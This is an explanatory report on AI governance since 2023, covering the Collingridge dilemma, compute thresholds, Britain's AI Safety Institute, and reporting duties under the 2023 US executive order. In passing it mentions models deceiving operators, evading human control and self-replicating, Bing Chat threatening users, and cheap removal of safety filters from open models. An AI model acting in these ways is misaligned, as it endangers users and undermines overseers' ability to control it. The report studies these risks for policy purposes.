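# Learning Before Limiting: Reporting Duties and Government Access to Frontier AI Models since 2023

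## What problem were reporting duties and model access meant to solve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. By 2023 a small number of companies, most of them American, were building such models, and governments had few ways of their own to find out what those companies had made. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report on their largest models and computing clusters. In November the British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced models, including before their public release if the companies consented. Both measures aimed at visibility, meaning a government's knowledge of the models companies are building, what those models can do and how the companies guard them.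 Neither gave officials a general power to stop a model.

An information-first strategy means learning about a technology before deciding whether to limit it. The strategy responds to a problem older than AI, and the best-known statement of that problem comes from a book about cars, pollution and power stations.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a government can most easily change a technology early on, when nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Some people may well suspect a harm early, but they lack evidence good enough to win the argument for restricting something that people want and firms are investing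 in.

The dilemma joins two difficulties. The information problem is that, early on, nobody can tell which effects will need controlling. The power problem is that, by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and costly. (*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) uses almost the same pair of terms, with "knowledge problem" for the first.)

Collingridge drew on the history of the automobile, nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. The early motor car illustrates the information problem. In 1905 the trade paper Commercial Motor published a notice, *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, reproducing notes by an officer of the Automobile Club, who blamed hostility to cars chiefly on the dust they raised. Dust was a real nuisance, and a government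 responding to those complaints might well have legislated about it. Regulators took up exhaust pollution much later. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, and only then began cleaning them up. Such effects become evident as people buy a technology, use it at scale and arrange their lives around it. No inspector could have collected some of the missing information in 1905, because it did not yet exist.

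Nuclear power was Collingridge's main example of the power problem. Reactors take a long time to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling explain that he treated these features as signs that a mistaken decision would be slow and expensive to undo. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generous growth in demand and expanded the existing system to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast looked right. This can happen without anyone being stubborn or corrupt, because the forecast makes expanding the existing system look safer than decentralising supply or saving energy.

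Experience since then does not support the dilemma in its starkest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the safety record of civil nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed the dilemma most strongly. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. The article attributes such successes to conditions that vary from case to case. Sometimes a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand. In nuclear power and aviation, a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and that description fits a general-purpose AI model. But there were few frontier developers in 2023, which gave governments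 some of the advantage they had with nuclear power.

Collingridge did not claim that the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, and he favoured technologies that stay easy to correct. But he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). This is a practical difficulty for AI, because a company can put a brand-new model into a product that millions of people already use. The model is then at its earliest stage while the business around it is well established. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, lists rapid iteration and opacity among the features of AI that make the dilemma worse.

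### Weights, compute and evaluations

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit the training data well. Anyone who copies the file of finished weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can often remove its safeguards, so the security of the weights matters as much as the behaviour of the public product.

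Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For large language models, engineers commonly use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

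A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty applies. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because a very large training run needs chips, electricity and buildings that are hard to hide. It is a rough measure, since two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, and it does not measure how well the developer protects either of them.

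To find out what a model can do, somebody has to test it. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for AISI's early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science;
- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and harm to privacy;
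- the security of the system, including whether attackers can break its safeguards;
- loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

### What governments could not see in 2023

A company could begin a training run lasting months without telling any public authority, so officials had no reliable list of the models in training. They also had no regular way to test a model before its release, when a warning would have been most useful. Officials largely had to rely on companies' own accounts of how well they protected their model weights from thieves, including foreign intelligence services. The UK government wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI firms, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify them.

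In her foreword to the same document, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957. She gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise".

Developers had an advantage because they held the models, the training records and the staff who had built them, and money increased that advantage. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those of academic institutions. That year the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. The money also drew researchers to industry, where around 70 per cent of those with a doctorate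 in AI now go, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. A government that wanted an independent opinion on a frontier model could no longer count on getting one from a university with a comparable model of its own.

The UK government blamed technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns for the gaps in understanding between industry and everyone else. It added that developers had no clear channel for sharing what they knew with it. Companies also had commercial reasons to keep quiet about unfinished products.

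This situation differs somewhat from the one Collingridge described, because he was writing mainly about effects that nobody could foresee. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that early in a technology's development, its consequences are either not well known at all or known only to the people closely involved in the work. A government can ask those people what they know, but when the consequences are not well known to anyone, it has to run a test, pay for research or wait.

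Companies also had gaps in their knowledge. The UK government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company might know precisely how its model answers chemistry questions without knowing which answers would most help a weapons programme.

Collingridge also gave a reason to distrust fields in which a few insiders supply the evidence. His example, which Genus and Stirling recount, was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an erroneous limit on safe exposure. Outside testing therefore has a purpose even when the developer is honest and has tested its model carefully.

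### Reporting, access and binding limits

A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government, for example, that it is training a model above a certain size or what its own tests have found. Because the company writes the report, officials learn at most what the company knows, and what they learn depends on which tests it chose and how it words the report.

Access lets the state's own testers use the model. They can repeat the company's tests, try others the company did not think of, and bring in classified expertise. Pre-deployment access lets outside testers do this before the public release. Their tests can produce knowledge that nobody had before, but they are limited to the time, tools and model versions that the company provides.

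A binding limit is a legal rule that can stop, delay or set conditions on the development or release of a model. Examples include licence requirements and rules that forbid release until the developer has met a safety standard.

Reporting duties are legally binding but don't limit what a developer may release, although people sometimes speak of them as limits. Suppose a developer tells the government that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If a reporting duty is the only law that applies, the company has complied and may release the model immediately. Government access to the model doesn't prevent release either. AISI's testers might find the same thing and tell both the company and ministers, but the UK government had said at the outset that the Institute was "not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe and that it would not hold responsibility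 for release decisions.

Reporting duties and model access therefore address only the information problem. The power problem concerns how hard it is to change course and whether the state has the legal and political means to do it, and even an excellent report doesn't remove those obstacles. Both instruments can help indirectly, since an early warning may reach legislators while change is still easy, and a company that expects outside testers may take more care. But somebody still has to act on the information, and neither instrument obliges anyone to. A limit set without information has the opposite weakness, because it requires action but may regulate the wrong thing.

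### Four questions about a model

"Information" is too broad a category to judge as a whole. A government that says it wants to understand frontier AI is asking at least four questions, and the answers become available at different times and to different people.

| Question | An example | Who can answer, and when |
|---|---|---|
| What exists? | Is a company training a model larger than any before it? | The developer, before training starts |
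| What can it do? | Can the model find and exploit flaws in software? | The developer or outside testers, once there is a model to test |
| How does it behave in use? | Do its safeguards hold when millions of people use it? | Testers in part; the rest emerges after release |
| What harm follows in the world? | Do criminals carry out more successful attacks? | Nobody with confidence before release; later, those who track incidents and victims |

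Reporting suits the first question best, because the developer already has the answer. Access suits the second, though the UK government itself said that evaluations may not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities. A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing, since a better tester might have succeeded.

On the third question, testers can imitate hostile users but cannot reproduce the variety of real ones, or foresee every tool and business process customers will connect to the model. The British plan partly addressed this by calling for evaluations of societal impact after deployment as well as before, using incident reports and data on how people use the systems.

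The fourth question is the one Collingridge posed, since his dilemma concerns harmful social consequences. Good answers to the first two questions are not enough to answer it. If testers establish that a model can write working attack code, officials have learned something important about the model, but the number of attacks that follow will also depend on how many criminals use it, what they could already do without it, and how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems repair them.

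## Why gather information before setting limits?

The case for an information-first strategy depends on five claims:

1. The risks are uncertain.
2. A wrong early rule is costly.
3. The government can get useful information soon and cheaply.
4. The government will act on what it learns.
5. Acting later will still be possible.

Uncertainty and the consequences of mistakes are reasons to delay setting limits. But delay won't necessarily lead to a better decision, because a government may learn nothing in the meantime or fail to use what it learns.

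### The alternatives in 2023

Licensing was the most restrictive of the main alternatives. It requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before training one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Alongside standards and enforcement, it proposed registration and reporting so that regulators would know enough to aim the rules at the right targets. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which such regulation would have covered. The group worried about stifling innovation, but also about regulating too slowly to keep pace with the technology.

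The European Union was already drafting a general law on AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) describes the provisional deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2023. The deal created a category for general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train the most powerful models of the day.

In July 2023, the White House persuaded seven frontier AI companies to make voluntary commitments, including to report their systems' capabilities and limitations. The British technology secretary then asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, and all of them did so before the AI Safety Summit that November. Promises like these can take effect immediately, but a company that breaks one faces embarrassment at most.

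A government could also have relied on existing law and industry standards, as advocates of "permissionless innovation" recommended. The American reporting duty was stricter than the voluntary commitments but less strict than a licence requirement, while British testing remained voluntary.

### Uncertain risks and costly mistakes

The argument for monitoring AI predates ChatGPT. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, complained that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments. They wanted governments to measure AI systems routinely, much as they measure inflation or road traffic, to track changes. They had a working example in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different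 demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark saw monitoring partly as protection against bad rules, because they predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, nasty surprises would produce "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

They expected officials to test products that any customer could buy, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to company information. That access would have been too limited for frontier models in 2023, when the most pressing questions were about models not yet on sale.

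An evaluation can miss some of what a model can do. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Researchers had wide access to it for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it performed when told to "think step-by-step", so a regulator who examined it in its first week would have underrated it.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then the British prime minister, said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because AI was still poorly understood. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He also thought it wrong to leave companies "marking their own homework", since they had an incentive to compete and did not always understand their own models. He therefore wanted testers inside government, and had already put £100 million into a taskforce to do this work.

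Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the prime minister's premise "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He was right about many harms. NIST's facial recognition results were already four years old, so a government that wanted to legislate on biased systems had evidence to use. Much less was known about whether the next generation of models would help someone build a weapon. Sunak's question was a fair reason to delay some rules, but he used it to justify a general policy.

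UK ministers warned in 2024 that premature binding measures might fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. The warning appears in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to a consultation on an earlier white paper.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give two examples of technology outpacing legislation. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to address home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had SB 1047 become law, legislators would have needed a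 second bill to correct the figure. Winter and Bullock add that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. A law can therefore become entrenched, as Collingridge thought a technology could.

However, some mistaken rules do much more harm than others. A ban on releasing a harmless model stops people from using it at all, while a requirement to secure the model's weights costs the developer some money and leaves the public product much the same. The argument that it is too soon to regulate is therefore stronger against a ban than against a security requirement.

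### How soon and how cheaply?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might share what they know. They would give details of training runs and planned uses only to government, because competitors could exploit them. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with government, independent experts, and other developers that contributed their own reports.

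The reporting scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed would collect information earlier than existing databases do. The AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports, but they concern tangible harms from systems already in use. The proposed scheme would also cover near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, for instance, a developer would report signs that a model could find and exploit software flaws, along with any theft of the model's weights.

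Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies is tiny. They calculate that a reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Their estimate excludes the testing and security work that the emails would describe, though the largest developers had already promised to do much of it.

Reporting duties place the larger burden on governments. An agency that receives these reports must be able to keep them secret, understand them, respond to them and stay independent of the companies. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years. Governments therefore have to start preparing well before they need the information.

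They call their strategy radical because it would avoid over-regulation in the short term but spend almost any amount of public money on the capacity to regulate well later. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the 5 per cent chance that it proved useful would justify it many times over. This argument assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI as significant as the industrial revolution may well arrive within ten years. Someone who doubts that could accept the reporting duties and still want an ordinary budget.

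Information that is easy to collect may also be unreliable, because companies can misreport by accident or on purpose. A legal duty to disclose test results may even discourage a company from testing thoroughly, since it has nothing alarming to disclose if it never looked. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports, but punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

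### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how the five claims fit together. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a new generation of models poses a severe risk and a 0.8 chance that it is harmless. The government can impose a restrictive rule or not, and society suffers these losses:

| | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models are harmful (probability 0.2) | 100 | 10 |
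| Models are harmless (probability 0.8) | 0 | 30 |

The 30 represents the benefits people lose when a rule restricts something harmless. With no further information, the expected losses are:

no rule: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

rule: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26

The government does better without a rule, even though it puts the chance of severe harm at 20%. A rule is better only when that chance exceeds 25%.

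Now suppose the government can run a test that raises an alarm in 70 per cent of harmful cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The government imposes the rule if there is an alarm and otherwise does nothing.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarm, rule | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Harmful, no alarm, no rule | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 100 | 6.0 |
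| Harmless, false alarm, rule | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Harmless, no alarm, no rule | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 9.8 |

The expected loss falls from 20 to 9.8, so the test is worth 10.2, minus the cost of running it. The test helps because its result can change the decision. After an alarm, the chance that the models are harmful rises from 0.2 to about 0.64 (0.14 divided by 0.22), far above the 0.25 at which a rule becomes worthwhile. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.08. Most of the remaining loss comes from harmful models that the test misses. If companies tested less rigorously for fear of having to report the results, and the catch rate fell from 70 to 30 per cent, the test would be worth only 3.

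So far the government has acted on every alarm, immediately. Suppose instead that it acts with probability q, whether the alarm is true or false, and that delay adds d to the loss when a rule arrives late in the harmful case. Acting on a true alarm then saves 90 − d, because the loss falls from 100 to 10 + d. Acting on a false alarm still costs 30. The value of the test becomes:

q × [0.14 × (90 − d) − 0.08 × 30]

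= q × (12.6 − 0.14d − 2.4)

= q(10.2 − 0.14d)

If the government has a 50% chance of acting (q = 0.5) and delay adds 20, the test is worth 0.5 × (10.2 − 2.8) = 3.7, little more than a third of its original value. If q is 0, the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

The value also reaches zero when d is about 73, since 10.2 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 72.9. A rule that late still reduces the loss in the harmful case from 100 to about 83. But the expected reduction in loss from true alarms then only equals the expected loss from false ones, and with any longer delay the government would do better to ignore the alarm.

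People who agree about the technology may still disagree about whether to test before setting limits. Someone who puts the chance of severe harm at 0.3, and has no test available, would prefer an immediate rule, with an expected loss of 24, to no rule, with an expected loss of 30. Testing first would reduce the expected loss to 13.2 if the government were certain to act without delay. But if the government acts on fewer than about 36 per cent of alarms, the immediate rule has the lower expected loss. Some of those who called for limits in 2023 may have trusted the tests but doubted that politicians would act on the results.

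### Would the government act?

Sunak said a great deal about understanding the risks and almost nothing about what finding would make him legislate. The UK government was more forthcoming the following February. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, and it listed what would have to be true first:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had identified a targeted measure that would reduce the risk;
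- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the problem;
- a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

AISI's tests could provide evidence about the safeguards but could hardly show how a law would affect competition. A minister could therefore receive an alarming result and still sincerely find that the government had not met its own conditions, so q is low in the calculation.

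In the United States the difficulty was legal. A duty to report does not stop a release, and Anderljung and Korinek thought it unclear whether any other power would let the government intervene. They mentioned the president's emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair business practices, and the Energy Department's authority over capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction. Congress had not designed any of these powers for that purpose.

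One way to raise q is to decide in advance. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. Legislators could provide, for example, that a developer must meet a stricter security standard once its model passes a certain test of hacking ability. They would then have the political argument before the alarm, and the delay would be shorter too. But somebody has to choose the condition beforehand, and may choose badly for the same reasons that make early rules risky.

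The formula also leaves out the possibility that reporting may change what companies do even if the government never acts. Anderljung and Korinek remark that a developer that must tell officials whether it follows NIST's guidance on managing AI risks would rather answer yes. Kolt and colleagues likewise count better safety practice among the main goals of reporting. This benefit doesn't depend directly on q, though it would probably fade if companies concluded that nobody would ever respond to a bad answer.

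### Would there still be time?

The UK government promised to "take our time to get this right". Whether it had that time depended on how fast the technology spread. Anderljung and Korinek point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months, and that a similarly capable open-source model appeared about two years after GPT-3's release. They also cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

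The value of d depends heavily on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it or add safeguards, and a late rule can still prevent most of the harm. Once the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a rule against releasing the model would prevent almost no harm. That puts d close to 90 and makes the alarm worthless. Waiting therefore suits closed models much better than open ones, and a government needs to see a model intended for open release before its weights are published.

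Winter and Bullock believe that governments that start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed the decisive window for a proportionate response. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets a tighter timetable, calling for governments to be ready to restrain development before AI systems can automate AI research. At a minimum, it recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with whistleblower protection.

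People who fear over-regulation and people who want to restrain AI development ask for much the same reports, which helps explain why reporting was an attractive policy in 2023. The two sides may still disagree about what should happen when a report is alarming.

### Can a demand for evidence prevent evidence?

A government that insists on good evidence before making any rule may rule out the measures that would produce that evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They quote Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and ask where such evidence is supposed to come from.

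Much of the information comes from the companies, which choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Some effects are harder to measure than others, and a government that waits for measurements will tend to neglect those that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

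Casper and colleagues compare recent appeals for evidence with the campaigns of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to put off regulation. They quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, who later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a warning about how the argument can be misused, but it doesn't prove anything about the motives of any particular person who makes it. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp.

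Their remedy is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as nutrition labeling rules do. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will reduce the ignorance. Mistakes also do less harm under a process rule. If a compute threshold catches the wrong company, a reporting duty gives that company some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban might force it to give up a product.

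This is also a reply to the objection. Reporting duties are process rules, so a government that makes companies report while it decides about limits is doing what Casper and colleagues recommend. The reply works only if the government adopts the duties. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against fifteen measures for producing evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By then President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order. Britain and the United States each fully met one of the fifteen, by having a government AI institute. The United States got partial credit for two more based on proposals that had not become law.

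Critics of reporting duties say that these duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this will happen only if the information persuades people that heavier regulation is needed, and that a democracy should not need protection from facts about the products it uses.

They also explain why a legal duty might produce better evidence than voluntary reporting. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document later. A legal duty to document risks removes that option. Whether a disclosure duty discourages testing depends on how it is drafted. A company that must report only the tests it runs can run fewer, but one that must assess its risks and report the result can't avoid looking for dangers so easily. It may still do the assessment badly.

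The objection applies more strongly to Britain's policy than to the American one. The binding obligations that the UK government said it might one day impose on frontier developers included transparency measures, for example about training data. The government therefore postponed some of the rules that would have given it more information, along with those that might have stopped a model. In the meantime, it depended on what companies agreed to show AISI.

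## What did the 2023 US order make companies report, and what came of it?

Most of the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 told government officials what to do, as executive orders usually do. But Section 4.2 also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from private companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in a client briefing titled *The AI Executive Order*, called these direct obligations on businesses the order's noteworthy feature. For about a year, the United States had the kind of legal duty to report that Britain had postponed.

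### The duties in section 4.2

The text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists three subjects on which developers had to report:

- training, including current and planned work on a covered model and the company's protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- weights, including who owns them, who holds them and how the company guards them;
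- red-team results, meaning how the model performed when testers deliberately looked for flaws and dangerous abilities, along with what the company did about the problems.

NIST was to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any such tests it had run on four dangers: that a model could help people outside governments obtain biological weapons, find software flaws and write code to exploit them, use software to influence "real or virtual events", or replicate itself.

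A separate duty covered computing clusters, which are large groups of machines linked closely enough to work on one task. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a big enough cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department. This applied even to owners that trained no models and only rented out machines.

A developer knows whether it is training a large model and where it keeps the weights, so it could hardly claim ignorance of either. It had more discretion over red-teaming, because the interim wording covered tests that the company "has conducted" and section 4.2 did not require it to conduct any. The order also set no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a company with poor security could comply by describing that security accurately.

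The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and useful in many contexts. They also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities, which was sensible because people often find ways around safeguards.

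That definition depends on what a finished model can do, so nobody could apply it before training. The order therefore covered "potential" dual-use models and used training compute to identify them. Morrison Foerster noted that the compute thresholds don't mention dual-use models, and guessed that the drafters assumed any model above the thresholds would be one.

### From operations to days and chips

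The order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, interim thresholds applied:

- 10²⁶ operations for models in general;
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins;
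- a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, with all its machines in one data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

Dividing the first figure by the third shows how long a cluster at the threshold would take to train a model at the threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If the cluster achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, which engineers call 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation becomes:

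10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster duty covered any installation that could produce a reportable model in about a month. A cluster half that size would need about 58 days, and its owner wouldn't have to report it, but the developer would still have to report the model. At the same utilisation, the larger cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. Models of genes and proteins are usually much smaller than general language models, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed practically all of them.

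Morrison Foerster puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which is about three times the biological threshold but only about 1/318 of the general one. By the rule of thumb from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens), a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the general threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters. Time quoted a person at a government briefing who said an official had explained that the administration set the threshold to exclude existing models and probably cover the next generation.

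The order didn't specify which measure of chip speed to use for its cluster threshold. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, using a rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for each chip. That rate probably assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, which doubles its advertised speed. Without sparsity, the threshold is about 100,000 chips, so the owner of a cluster of 70,000 H100s could have argued that it didn't have to report it.

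### A defence-supply law applied to software

A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to impose duties on private companies by executive order. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Its best-known provisions let the government put its orders ahead of those from a manufacturer's other customers and help pay for new production capacity.

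A less well-known provision, section 705, gives the president broad power to demand information, including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony, where necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Bureau) uses it to run compulsory surveys. Steptoe, another law firm, mentions a recent survey of the semiconductor industry. Such surveys typically cover employment, suppliers, finances, production and research.

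The Bureau explained why it treated AI as part of that industrial base in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a Federal Register notice published that September. Makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for weapons, where an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. The government wanted to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities because the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models.

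Critics thought this stretched the law. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that the information power exists only to serve the Act's purposes, which concern the supply of what the country needs for its defence. Earlier presidents had used the Act to expand mining, build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra suspected that officials wanted the information mainly to design future regulation, which Congress had not authorised. She thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to conclude that Congress gave the executive a decision of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly.

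Mehra nevertheless conceded that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure duties from the wording of section 705. To argue that the order strayed from national defence, she quotes passages about bias, fraud, job losses and labelling AI-generated content, but these come from its opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which set out the duties, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure and lists dangers including biological weapons and attacks on software. She even expected courts to defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would overlap considerably with what section 4.2 required.

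The objection is stronger when applied to the reports' purpose. An industrial survey normally records the state of an industry at one time, while section 4.2 called for continuing reports on individual products. Officials also publicly described the scheme as a safety check. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told the press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Mintz, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024). A judge could reasonably have asked why a law about defence supplies should apply to a consumer chatbot. The government's best answer was that a model that can help write attack code matters to national defence whoever its customers are.

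Using section 705 also meant that the information companies supplied was confidential. Officials may not publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. This made it easier for companies to share trade secrets and security details, but people outside government had more difficulty learning what they had shared.

### What did companies report in 2024?

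The Bureau issued its first compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports, especially of safety test results.

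The same announcement mentioned a proposal to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their computers to train the most powerful models. The proposal came from another part of section 4.2, one that relied on the president's emergency economic powers. It would have covered foreign developers that the survey of American companies did not include.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the survey required companies to report "every time they train a new large language model", according to the news article *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. This overstated the duty, which applied only above the thresholds, and in early 2024 companies trained many language models far below them. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* reported that she did not say what action the government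 might take on the information.

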